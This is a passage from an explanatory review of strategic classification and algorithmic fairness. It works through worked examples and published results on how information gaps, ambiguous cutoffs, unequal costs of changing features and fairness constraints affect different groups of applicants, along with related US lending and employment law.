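Individual results also vary widely around these averages. At a noise level of 1, about 14 per cent of the lower-cost group and 13 per cent of the higher-cost group make changes that lower their scores. If the university publishes a single vague description that misleads everyone in the same way, the errors do not cancel out, so the gap in score gains could be larger or smaller than 0.417.

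### Combining the signal with a prior belief

More careful people would allow for the noise. In the second version of the model, which takes its account of beliefs from *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people start with a prior belief about the weights, centred on w₀ with a standard deviation of γ for each weight. They know how noisy the signal is, and they act on

m = w₀ + β(S − w₀), where β = γ²/(γ² + σ²).

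The noisier the signal, the less attention they pay to it. With no useful signal, they simply act on w₀.

The effect on the groups is easier to see from the net benefit of someone who acts on weights m when the true weights are w:

½wᵀA⁻¹w − ½(w − m)ᵀA⁻¹(w − m).

The first term is what she would gain if she knew the rule, and the second is the price of her mistake. Both are larger for the lower-cost group, which gains more from knowing the rule and loses more from any given mistake. Writing D for A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹ and averaging over the noise, the gap in net benefit is

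½wᵀDw − ½[(1 − β)²(w − w₀)ᵀD(w − w₀) + β²σ² tr D].

The first term in the square brackets comes from errors in the prior, and the second comes from errors in the signal. People give less weight to a signal they know is noisy, so β²σ² never exceeds γ²/4, and the gap therefore stays bounded however noisy the signal becomes.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that the gap is smallest at an intermediate noise level if

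γ² tr D > 2(w − w₀)ᵀD(w − w₀).

If the true weights were drawn at random from the prior, the expression (w − w₀)ᵀD(w − w₀) would average γ² tr D. The condition therefore holds when the prior guess is less than half as wrong, in squared terms, as people expect. People then underestimate how accurate their prior guess is, so a noisy signal leads them to worse decisions than no signal would. If the condition fails, the gap shrinks steadily as noise increases.

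For example, suppose both groups in the paper's example initially believe that each feature has a weight of 0.75, with γ = 1.

| Disclosure | Lower-cost group's net benefit | Higher-cost group's net benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| Noise of 1.07 | 0.175 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| None | 0.328 | 0.148 | 0.180 |

The gap in net benefit is smallest where both groups are worst off. Minimizing the gap in score gains would instead favor full disclosure, where that gap is smallest at 0.417, compared with 0.438 under no disclosure. The smallest gap in net benefit can also be negative, meaning that the lower-cost group does worse than the other. With γ = 2, this happens at every noise level between about 0.77 and 5.6, and the groups are equal at either end of that range.

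Avasarala and colleagues suggest that disclosure lets the lower-cost group exploit its advantage and also helps everyone avoid poor choices, which they say mostly benefits the higher-cost group. The formula for net benefit does not support the claim that the higher-cost group benefits most from avoiding poor choices. When both groups hold the same beliefs, correcting a given mistake always saves the lower-cost group more, although the higher-cost group's saving may be a larger share of its benefit.

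### Groups that learn from different peers

People may also learn the rule from friends who have already applied. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, members of each group see the features and scores of earlier applicants from their own group and fit a linear rule to this data. If none of an applicant's peers did any extracurricular activities, she cannot tell from their scores whether such activities count. The model assumes she gives them no weight and puts no effort into them.

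Groups that know different parts of the rule can make very unequal effort even when their costs are identical. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.1 and 0.995, and changing either feature by d costs ½d². A group that can learn only about the first feature raises it by 0.1 and gains 0.01 in score. A group that can learn only about the second raises it by 0.995 and gains 0.99. An observer who saw only these changes might conclude that the first group faced much higher costs.

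The paper tested the idea on Taiwanese credit data and American census data. It gave both groups the same costs but limited each group's knowledge of the rule to five main directions in its own data. In the census data, the gap in improvement was 0.66 between people from western countries and everyone else, and 0.15 between younger and older people. In the credit data, it was 0.05 between groups with different levels of education. The researchers chose these groups based on common ideas about who mixes with whom, and did not observe anyone learning from peers. The results therefore show how much such information gaps could matter, but not how large they are in practice.

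The paper also concludes that information gaps alone cannot lower a group's true quality when the groups' costs are proportional and the decision-maker maximises total improvement. This is not true in general. The proof wrongly treats the product of two projection matrices as positive semidefinite, and the conclusion fails in the following example. Suppose costs are identical, and a unit of the first feature adds 1 to true quality while a unit of the second subtracts 5. One group can learn only how the first feature affects the score. In the other group, each member's two features are equal, so members learn only how the score responds when both change together. For score weights of a given overall size, total improvement is greatest when the weights on the two features are in the proportion −1 to −2. Members of the first group then learn that the first feature lowers their score, so they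 reduce it and their true quality falls.

Avasarala and colleagues consider groups that differ both in what they know about the rule and in their costs of changing features. In their example, a bank's applicants include people with formal jobs, who know how steady income and tax returns count, and gig workers, who know more about other features. The table uses their numerical example, in which each group knows the true weights of some features, gives the others no weight, and receives no further information.

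| Lower-cost group knows | Higher-cost group knows | Score gains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | Both features | 0.75 / 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Both features | First only | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First only | Both features | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Second only | Both features | 0.25 / 0.33 | −0.08 |
| Second only | First only | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 |

Full disclosure brings the gap to 0.42 in every case. This narrows the gap if the higher-cost group knew less before disclosure, but widens it if that group's better knowledge was making up for its higher costs. Avasarala and colleagues expect equal score gains to be rare, because closing the gap for every possible set of weights requires that the higher-cost group knows the whole rule and the lower-cost group does not. The requirement is weaker for a particular set of weights, as the last row shows.

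Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) assume in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that people imitate similar applicants they have seen accepted. Two people with the same features and costs may then respond differently because they have seen different applicants accepted.

### When people do not know the cutoff

A small mistake about a cutoff can waste all of a person's effort. Suppose the university in the running example uses a cutoff of 0.7, but everyone believes it is 0.68. Applicants who raise their scores stop at 0.68 and fail. The mistake keeps out 25 per cent of the lower-cost group and 12.5 per cent of the higher-cost group, all of whom would have got in by raising their scores, and leaves both groups with a selection rate of 30 per cent. If everyone believed the cutoff was 0.72, only 2 per cent of each group would miss out, because they would wrongly think the cutoff was out of reach.

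In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show that even small errors in what people learn about a hidden rule can change the decisions for a large number of them, because those who respond to the rule cluster at its decision boundary. Using data on loan requests, they find that hiding the rule can disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have fewer past decisions to learn from. Their model uses one cost function for everyone, so this harm does not depend on unequal costs.

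An applicant who is unsure of the cutoff may aim high to be safe. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) consider a decision-maker who announces a range of possible rules. People in their model make a change only if it guarantees acceptance under all of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cutoff in this way is equivalent to publishing it and raising everyone's costs.

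Their model has a single cost function, but the same reasoning applies to each group in the running example. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.7, but the university says only that it is between 0.7 and 0.75. Applicants aim for 0.75, so each group's reach below the true cutoff falls by 0.05. The lower-cost group's reach falls from 0.25 to 0.20, as if its cost had risen from 4 to 5 per unit. The higher-cost group's reach falls from 0.125 to 0.075, as if its cost had risen from 8 to 13.3. The ratio of the groups' reaches rises from 2 to 2.7. If the range extended to 0.825, nobody in the higher-cost group who started below 0.7 would get in, but members of the lower-cost group who started at 0.575 or above still would.

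The equivalence applies to who is accepted, but not to the costs applicants incur. Applicants who start between 0.7 and 0.75 incur costs to raise their scores although they would have been accepted anyway. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that, for a fixed rule, more ambiguity never lowers the social burden when it is measured as the cost of guaranteed acceptance. In the running example, the range from 0.7 to 0.75 raises the social burden gap from 0.16 to 0.25. The burden can fall when the decision-maker chooses the rule and the ambiguity together. In one of Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulations, it first fell and then rose moderately as the number of possible rules increased.

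Hiding the weights has a different effect from hiding the cutoff. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm that says its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which, so applicants have to prepare for both. Suppose a university says it will use either a test or coursework, and an applicant is 0.1 short on each. With the costs from the earlier example, preparing for both costs 0.7 in the lower-cost group and 1.6 in the higher-cost group. The higher-cost applicant gives up, although she could have got in for 0.4 if she had known only coursework would count.

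### When poor information is like a higher cost

Someone who underestimates every weight by the same proportion responds as if her costs were higher. With quadratic costs and a linear score, a person who thinks each weight is half its true size makes the same changes as a fully informed person with twice her costs. This describes applicants who know what a college looks for but underestimate what they stand to gain. Someone who doesn't know that a feature counts can act as if the cost of changing it were infinite, provided that changing it does not affect the cost of changing the others.

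Underestimating the weights can lead people to make the same changes as higher costs would, but the cost of making those changes differs. In the paper's example, members of the lower-cost group who believe both weights are half their true values gain 0.375 in score at a cost of 0.094. If they knew the rule but had twice the costs, they would gain the same amount at a cost of 0.188. Telling people the true weights would restore their full response in the first case but have no effect in the second, because they already know the weights.

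A wrong belief about the rule can also lead people to change their features in the wrong direction, which a higher cost cannot explain. In this model, a fully informed person's cost is always exactly half her gain in score, whatever her cost matrix. At a noise level of 1, people in the lower-cost group who take the signal at face value incur an average cost of 1.125 to gain 0.75. Some lower their own scores, which nobody who knew the rule would do.

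People's mistakes may also follow a pattern instead of cancelling out as random errors do. In user studies by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, even when shown the weights. The bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were less equal.

The same bias can affect two groups differently because their costs differ. In the earlier example of a test and coursework, suppose everyone thought the test counted only 1.2 times as much as coursework, instead of twice as much. The lower-cost group would switch from the test to coursework, so for a cost of 1 it would add 0.33 to its weighted total instead of 0.5. The higher-cost group would stay with coursework and still add 0.25 for the same cost.

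## Why equal selection rates do not equalise costs

Decision-makers who want to treat groups fairly usually look at who gets accepted. Statistical parity requires a rule to select the same share of each group, and equal true positive rates require it to select the same share of each group's qualified members. Both constraints depend only on which side of the cutoff people fall, not on how far they are from it or what it would cost them to reach it. Suppose a university rejects 70 of every 100 applicants from each of two groups, so the selection rates are equal. The rejected applicants may still be 0.05 short of the cutoff on average in one group and 0.35 short in the other, and the same increase in score may cost the second group twice as much.

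Researchers usually check these constraints against the features people have before responding to the rule. In the running example, a common cutoff of 0.7 satisfies both constraints when checked this way, since it selects 30 per cent of each group and 60 per cent of each group's qualified members. After people respond, it selects 55 per cent of the lower-cost group and 42.5 per cent of the higher-cost group. Both groups started with the same scores, so the whole difference is due to their unequal costs.

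### How selection rates relate to required costs

Keswani and Celis ask whether a rule with equal selection rates also equalises the costs required of each group. They mainly average these costs over everyone in a group, but they also try averaging over qualified people only.

A group's required cost depends on its average shortfall, which is how far its members start below its cutoff on average, counting anyone already above it as zero. The average shortfall equals the share of the group that the rule rejects before anyone responds, multiplied by those people's mean distance from the cutoff. If each extra point costs members of a group between 6 and 10, the group's required cost is between 6 and 10 times its average shortfall.

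Theorem 3.4 in the paper uses these limits to bound the gap in required cost between two groups, which may have different cutoffs and starting features. The gap is at most the higher-cost group's upper limit minus the lower-cost group's lower limit, and at least the higher-cost group's lower limit minus the lower-cost group's upper limit.

With evenly spread scores and a cutoff of 0.7, both groups have an average shortfall of 0.245. If a point costs 3 to 5 in one group and 6 to 10 in the other, the gap between their average costs is between 0.245 and 1.715. If the first range were 3 to 7, the lower limit would be −0.245, and we could not tell from the theorem which group faces the higher cost.

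When each group has a constant cost per unit, the two limits coincide and the theorem gives the gap exactly. At equal selection rates, it is

gap = R(k_B m_B − k_A m_A).

Here R is the share of each group that the rule rejects before anyone responds. The unit cost is k_A for the lower-cost group A and k_B for the higher-cost group B, and m_A and m_B are the mean distances of rejected people from their group's cutoff. Equal selection rates give both groups the same R, but they don't restrict the bracketed difference, k_B m_B − k_A m_A. In the running example, R is 0.7 and the mean distance is 0.35 in both groups, so the cost gap is 0.7 × (8 × 0.35 − 4 × 0.35) = 0.98.

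The formula also shows that equalising selection rates handles some differences in features better than differences in costs. Suppose raising a score costs 4 per unit in both groups, but starting scores run evenly from 0.2 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.8 in the other. Cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.5 then reject 62.5 per cent of each group, and rejected applicants in both groups fall short by 0.25 on average, so the gap is zero. When unit costs are equal and one group's scores are the other's shifted down, equalising selection rates also equalises required costs. If the groups have the same scores and only their unit costs differ, the gap is R·m·(k_B − k_A), which stays positive unless the university rejects nobody.

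A difference in the spread of two groups' scores is harder to correct than a shift. At equal selection rates, doubling a group's spread doubles the mean distance of its rejected members from the cutoff, which raises the required cost as much as doubling the unit cost would. Keswani and Celis simulated two groups of 500 people with a linear cost and bell-shaped score distributions, one twice as wide as the other. Under a rule that constrained selection rates, the gap in cost between the groups grew as the spreads grew. The constraint allowed the rates to differ by up to 40 percentage points, so the simulation illustrates the direction of the effect but not the size of the gap that would remain if the rates were exactly equal.

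They also conclude that when one group's scores are lower, its selection rate must be at least as high as the other group's for the cost gap to be low. This is too strong. Suppose both groups have the same unit cost, and scores run evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.5 in the other. Cutoffs of 0.6 and about 0.42 give both groups an average shortfall of 0.18, and so the same required cost. But these cutoffs select 40 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. Costs can therefore be equal when selection rates are very unequal, in either direction.

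### Closing the gap in the running example

If the lower-cost group's cutoff stays at 0.7, the university can close the gap of 0.98 in required cost by lowering the higher-cost group's cutoff to about 0.495. With these cutoffs, it would select 50.5 per cent of the higher-cost group and 30 per cent of the lower-cost group if nobody changed their features. Other aims lead to other cutoffs. In the table, each gap is the higher-cost group's required cost minus the lower-cost group's.

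| Aim | Higher-cost group's cutoff | Its selection rate before / after response | Gap, everyone | Gap, qualified only | Mistakes in the higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection before response | 0.7 | 30% / 42.5% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 7.5% wrongly rejected |
| Equal required cost, qualified only | 0.641 | 35.9% / 48.4% | 0.67 | 0 | 1.6% wrongly rejected |
| Equal selection after response | 0.575 | 42.5% / 55% | 0.34 | −0.115 | 5% wrongly accepted |
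| Equal required cost, everyone | 0.495 | 50.5% / 63% | 0 | −0.16 | 13% wrongly accepted |

A university that foresees applicants' responses and equalises the final selection rates removes about two thirds of the gap among all applicants. Among qualified applicants, it overshoots, so the lower-cost group faces the higher required cost. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* aims for the same kind of equality after people respond. It allows each group its own cost function and its own distribution from which cutoffs are drawn at random, and it finds these distributions by linear programming, a method for optimising under constraints. In the running example, the two groups' average cutoffs would still have to differ by 0.125, so drawing cutoffs at random does not avoid treating the groups differently.

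The cost each group actually incurs, averaged over all its members, is the same in every row, at 0.125 for the lower-cost group and 0.0625 for the higher-cost group. When scores are evenly spread, moving a cutoff changes which applicants respond, but not how many respond or how far they move. A constraint on required cost can therefore be fully satisfied without changing the cost either group actually incurs.

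### Experiments with credit scores and incomes

Keswani and Celis tested their approach on samples from the TransUnion credit data, with about 116,000 scores for white borrowers and 16,000 for Black borrowers. They tried all 10,000 pairs of cutoffs from 1 to 100, with one cutoff for each group. Raising a score by one point cost both groups the same, so these results depend on differences in starting scores, not in cost.

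Whenever both groups had the same cutoff, the rule selected white borrowers at a higher rate, and the required cost for Black borrowers was at least as high as for white borrowers. The earlier range of gaps, from −12 to 30, is for rules with separate cutoffs and nearly equal selection rates, and may include rules no lender would use. If both cutoffs were 100, for example, almost nobody would qualify, selection rates would be nearly equal, and the gap would be roughly the difference between the groups' mean scores. The experiment shows that equal selection does not determine the gap, but it does not show how large the gap would be under a sensible lending rule.

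They then looked for the most accurate rule whose upper limit on the gap was zero or less. It was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the best unconstrained rule, and its gap was −0.21. When they averaged costs only over borrowers who repaid, accuracy was again 86 per cent and the gap was −0.03.

Under the squared cost mentioned earlier, moving from x to x′ costs x′² − x². An extra point near the top of the scale therefore costs about 200, so the assumed maximum of 100 per point holds only for cutoffs up to 50.

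The method also covers rules that add up several features. With linear costs, the exact formula for the gap still applies, because required cost remains proportional to the shortfall in the total. With quadratic costs, the paper gives only an upper limit on the gap and assumes both groups have the same cost function. That limit is a positive multiple of the disadvantaged group's average shortfall, so a decision-maker who required the limit to be zero would have to accept everyone in that group. Calculating the gap directly would be better, since the paper's proof includes an exact formula for each person's required cost.

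The experiment with unequal costs used census data on about 251,000 Californians, 93 per cent of them white and 7 per cent Black. The rules predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Keswani and Celis assumed that every change cost Black people twice as much as white people. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Black selection rate minus white selection rate | Gap in required cost |
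|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| An earlier method for fair logistic regression | −0.08 | 1.88 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| Constraint on required cost | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Equalising selection rates halved the cost gap. Nearly eliminating it meant selecting Black people at a rate 24 percentage points higher than the rate for white people, and accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.82. The selection rates and accuracy are calculated from the features in the data, before anyone changes them in response to the classifier.

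The researchers did not repeat the experiment with equal costs, but their figures give a lower bound on the effect of the doubling. Under the equal-selection rule, Black people's required cost exceeds white people's by 1.12, so it must be at least 1.12. Halving Black people's costs without changing the rule would therefore reduce the gap by at least 0.56. This means at least half of the remaining gap is due to the doubling, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

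### When a fair rule becomes less fair

Constraints on selection rates can also widen the gap they are meant to reduce. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares the most accurate cutoff with one that balances accuracy against the difference in the groups' selection rates. The decision-maker chooses the balanced cutoff assuming that nobody will change their features in response. When people do, the balanced cutoff can produce a larger difference in selection rates than the most accurate one. The groups have the same cost function, so this reversal comes from differences in their starting features.

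In an invented example, two groups are the same size. Scores in the disadvantaged group are spread evenly from 0 to 1. High scores are more common in the advantaged group, where the share of people scoring below any x is x². In both groups, people are qualified if they score at least 0.6, and raising a score costs 4 per unit, which gives everyone a reach of 0.25.

| | Cutoff 0.6, most accurate | Cutoff 0.8, chosen for fairness |
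|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates before response | 24 points | 16 points |
| Difference after response | 23 points | 25 points |
| Mistakes before response | 0% | 24% |
| Mistakes after response | 24% | 5% |

The difference in selection rates is largest at a cutoff of 0.5 and shrinks on either side. Raising the published cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore makes the rule fairer before anyone changes their features, mainly by rejecting borderline people, among whom the advantaged group is overrepresented. But these people are close enough to the new cutoff to change their features and be selected again. These changes lower the effective cutoff from 0.8 to 0.55, near the point where the groups differ most. When the published cutoff is 0.6, they lower the effective cutoff to 0.35, past that point.

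Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a single score and under mild conditions on the data, a reversal occurs for some range of reaches if and only if the fair cutoff is stricter than the most accurate one. The stricter cutoff can also become the more accurate one after people respond, as in the example.

The researchers looked for reversals in data on reoffending, law students' bar exam results and crime in American communities. With rules based on a single feature, the fair cutoff was stricter in nearly every case. With several features, they used three common types of model and two methods for imposing fairness. Reversals were common in the law school and community data but infrequent in the reoffending data. Reversal depends on how far people can change their features, and the researchers chose a range of values for this, so the experiments do not establish how often reversals happen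 in practice.

Unequal costs add a separate effect. If the disadvantaged group in the example faced a cost of 8 per unit, the difference after people respond would be 35 points at the cutoff of 0.6 and 37 points at 0.8. The fairness constraint would still increase the difference by 2 points, but unequal costs would add 12.5 points under both rules. Raising the cutoff by everyone's reach would also no longer work as a correction, because reach would differ between the groups.

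Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask in *Partial Fairness Awareness* whether the decision-maker should keep the fairness constraint secret. In their model, publishing it can cause a reversal, while hiding it leads to fewer qualified people being accepted and higher manipulation costs for both groups, because people no longer know what to aim for. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies, and letting people learn from repeated decisions. Their model uses one cost function, so it does not show whether a higher-cost group could make as many attempts. Hiding the constraint would also have no effect in Estornell and colleagues' model if the cutoff remained public, because people in that model respond only to the cutoff.

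### Protecting the group with the most mistakes

*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* presents a method that minimises the highest error rate of any group and takes unequal costs into account from the start. The method assumes the decision-maker knows each group's cost function.

For general cost functions, the method trains a rule, checks each group's error rate after people respond, and gives more weight to groups with more errors in the next round. After many rounds, it picks one of the trained rules at random and publishes it before people respond. The proofs assume a procedure that can find the best rule for any set of weights. In the experiments, the researchers approximated this procedure by training an ordinary linear rule and then making it stricter.

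The experiments used four datasets, on crime, reoffending, credit and heart failure, and assigned each group a reach, meaning how far its members could change their features. They compared the minimax method with a simpler correction that ignores responses during training and then makes the rule stricter by the average person's reach. The two performed about equally well when every group had the same reach, and the minimax method's advantage grew as the groups' reaches diverged. This would be expected if an average correction is too small for a lower-cost group and too large for a higher-cost group.

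The paper focuses on outcomes, whereas earlier work examined the costs people must incur to be accepted, and the two can differ widely. In the running example, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to the minimax value of 0.6875 reduces the gap in required cost among all applicants only from 0.98 to 0.95.

### Should required costs be equal?

Keswani and Celis defend equal costs by treating feature changes as recourse, a way for people to reverse decisions that were wrong. One of their examples is automated moderation that flags Black activists' posts for mentioning race. The posts are inoffensive, but the activists have to spend time rewording them or replacing text with screenshots to get them past the software.

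In another example, two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit each receive a $1,200 stimulus payment. One puts all of it towards debt, while the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The first ends up with a higher credit score, although the two are arguably just as likely to repay a loan. Podimata likewise points out that qualified people have reason to change their features if they know the rule would otherwise reject them. In such cases, changing one's features without becoming more qualified corrects the rule's mistake.

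Keswani and Celis also draw on the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano, who distinguish between reversing a harmful decision and being able to count on reversing one if it is made. Someone who could never afford to contest a decision lacks that security even if no decision ever goes against her. This is a reason to care about required costs as well as actual spending.

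Lower costs also help unqualified people, and Keswani and Celis accept that their constraint could increase gaming. But they argue that gaming arises because the rule relies on features that are only superficially related to what it is meant to predict, and that this does not justify imposing higher costs on one group, especially if those features already favour the majority.

The objection is more serious if the university equalises costs among all applicants than if it does so only among qualified ones. In the running example, equalising required costs among all applicants means wrongly accepting 13 per cent of the higher-cost group. People who start far below the cutoff account for most of the average required cost, so the university has to lower the cutoff a long way to offset it. Equalising costs among qualified applicants admits no unqualified members of the higher-cost group. If the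 groups are the same size, it also reduces mistakes overall, from 6.25 per cent of applicants under a common cutoff of 0.7 to 3.3 per cent. The recourse argument concerns people whom the rule wrongly rejects, so it supports equalising costs among qualified applicants better than it supports equalising them among all applicants.

Neither version gives the groups equal power to respond. Keswani and Celis write that equal costs ensure similar manipulation power, but in the running example the lower-cost group still has a reach of 0.25 and the higher-cost group 0.125. Separate cutoffs shorten the distance the higher-cost group has to cover, but they don't lower the cost of any part of that distance.

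Separate cutoffs also treat people with the same starting score differently. With cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.495, an applicant who starts at 0.4 can get in if she belongs to the higher-cost group but not if she belongs to the other. That may be defensible if her costs really are higher. But a member of the higher-cost group with low costs also gets the lower cutoff, while someone in the other group with high costs faces the higher one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* notes that constraints can also change incentives to respond, and by different amounts in different groups.

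The decision-maker also needs to know the costs, at least approximately. Suppose the university lowers one group's cutoff to 0.495 because it believes that group's cost per unit is twice the other's, when both groups' cost is 4 per unit. The required cost for the group with the lower cutoff would be 0.49, half of the other group's 0.98. Keswani and Celis suggest learning about costs from how rejected people have behaved, and acknowledge that errors would weaken their method.

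### Separate cutoffs under American law

A lender in the United States could not simply adopt the race-specific cutoffs in the credit experiment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, among other grounds, "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction" (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, final rule, 2026). Estornell and colleagues cite this kind of legal problem as their reason for using group membership to train a rule but not to apply it.

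The Act makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which meet particular social needs. Under the regulation in force until July 2026, a for-profit lender could restrict such a programme to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. The lender needed a written plan, and the programme had to serve people who would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms under the lender's usual standards. This test concerned access to credit, not the cost of raising a score, but a lender might have used it to justify a lower cutoff for a group that faced higher costs.

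The new rule, in effect since July 21, 2026, adds prohibitions and conditions for programmes that for-profit organisations offer or take part in. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule practically ends for-profit lenders' ability to offer these programmes. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

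Challenging a common cutoff that affects groups unequally has also become harder. In a disparate-impact claim, a plaintiff argues that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. The CFPB now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing them too, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

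The courts may not agree with the CFPB. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act permits disparate-impact claims, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the outcome unclear in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). One lawsuit against the rule is pending in the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed another in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

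Employment law addresses cutoffs more directly. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate-impact claims have a firmer basis in employment than in lending, because the Supreme Court recognised them in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A presidential order of 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but did not overturn *Griggs*.

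Neither list of protected characteristics includes low income or lack of wealth, though lenders may not discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance. A decision-maker who defined the higher-cost group by income would therefore face different legal questions from one who defined it by race or sex.

A decision-maker can also reduce the cost gap without separate cutoffs, by relying more on features whose costs differ less between groups. In the earlier example, a unit of test score costs 4 in one group and 12 in the other, while a unit of coursework costs 3 in the first group and 4 in the second. Suppose both groups' scores on each feature are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The gap in required cost is 1.96 with a cutoff of 0.7 on the test alone, and 0.245 with the same cutoff on coursework alone. The selection rates before anyone responds are the same in both cases.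 Whether the change is worth making depends on how well coursework identifies qualified applicants, which these costs do not measure.

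## When the effort is genuine improvement

If preparation makes people better qualified as well as raising their scores, a group with higher costs improves less and gets fewer places. Suppose that scores in the running example measure real ability and that studying raises it. The university then has no reason to discount the effects of studying, so it publishes a cutoff of 0.5, the level at which an applicant is qualified. Members of the lower-cost group study if they start at 0.25 or above, and members of the higher-cost group if they start at 0.375 or above. Half of each group was qualified beforehand. Afterwards, 75 per cent of the lower-cost group and 62.5 per cent of the higher-cost group are qualified. The university makes no mistakes, because it admits all the qualified applicants and no others.

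An employer who meets the same people a few years later sees the gap of 12.5 percentage points, which looks like feature bias even though both groups began with identical scores. Cost-function bias in one decision has become feature bias in the next, and the employer cannot tell from the later scores where it came from.

A strict cutoff offsets gaming, but it can also prevent improvement. With a cutoff of 0.7, only 55 per cent of the lower-cost group and 50 per cent of the higher-cost group end up qualified. Many applicants who would have studied to reach 0.5 find 0.7 too far away and do not study at all.

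### Stronger incentives for one group

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models effort of this kind. Each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, and that choice determines whether she qualifies for a favourable decision. The decision-maker sees only a noisy signal of her choice. The cost of complying varies within each group, and its distribution differs between groups. Some people have negative costs, so they would comply without any incentive.

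Let T be the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and F the chance for someone who does not. The stakes, r, are how much better off a favourable decision leaves her than an unfavourable one. She complies if her cost c satisfies

c ≤ r(T − F).

The share of a group that complies is therefore H(r(T − F)), where H(c) is the share of the group whose cost is c or less.

This offers a way around a well-known impossibility result about two fairness criteria. Error-rate balance requires T and F to be the same in both groups. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved people in each group to comply. If the groups comply at different rates, an informative rule generally cannot satisfy both criteria. Most earlier work took those rates as fixed, but a decision-maker who can change the stakes can change the rates.

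The paper gives three examples with normally distributed costs. The table shows the stakes each example requires if T is 0.8 and F is 0.3, values chosen here for illustration. Each cell lists the value for group X first, then the value for group Y.

| Example | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Compliance without incentives | Stakes | Compliance with these stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger incentives for Y | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 50% / 16% | 0 / 2 | 50% / 50% |
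| Lifting up | 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 50% / 16% | 4 / 4 | 84% / 84% |
| Levelling down | 0 / −1 | 2 / 1 | 50% / 84% | −4 / −4 | 16% / 16% |

In the first example, group Y's whole cost distribution is 1 higher than group X's. If both groups faced stakes of 2, 84 per cent of X and 50 per cent of Y would comply. A favourable decision would be right 93 per cent of the time in X and 73 per cent in Y. For both groups to comply at the same rate, Y's stakes must be 2 higher than X's, whatever X's stakes are. For instance, stakes of 2 for X and 4 for Y would get 84 per cent of each group to comply.

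Raising one group's stakes has the same effect on behaviour as lowering its update cost, because update costs are measured relative to the value of acceptance. The paper compares this to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. Burdens can still differ when both groups comply at the same rate. In the first example, the 34 per cent of group Y who start to comply bear an average cost of 0.54, while nobody in group X changes behaviour.

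In the second example, Y's costs are higher on average, but X has more members with very high costs because its costs vary more. Weak incentives bring more of X than of Y into compliance, while very strong incentives bring in more of Y. At stakes of 4, the two groups' compliance rates are equal, and both groups comply more than they would without incentives.

The third example shows what can go wrong if the stakes have to be the same for both groups. The two distributions have equal shares below only one cost level, −2, so common stakes can equalise compliance only if they are negative, meaning that a favourable decision leaves people worse off than an unfavourable one. Many people who would have complied willingly then stop complying, and compliance falls from 50 per cent in X and 84 per cent in Y to 16 per cent in both. This outcome satisfies both fairness criteria and treats the groups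 identically, but a regulator would probably not want it. With separate stakes, 4 for X and none for Y, 84 per cent of both groups would comply.

Equal stakes generally cannot satisfy both criteria if, at every cost level, a smaller share of one group than of the other has costs below that level. If the cost distributions cross, equal stakes can satisfy both criteria, but they avoid discouraging compliance only if a crossing lies at a cost of zero or more. A decision-maker would need to know a good deal about both distributions to find the right stakes, and the paper has no data on them. The model also applies only to behaviour that can still respond to the rule, which excludes a past criminal record.

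### When a fairness constraint weakens the reason to improve

The decision-maker may instead leave the stakes unchanged and use separate cutoffs to satisfy a constraint on selection rates. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, show that this can reduce improvement in the group it is supposed to help. People in their model can do nothing, game the rule or improve. Gaming and improvement each raise a person's score by an uncertain amount, but improvement costs more, tends to raise the score more and makes an unqualified person qualified.

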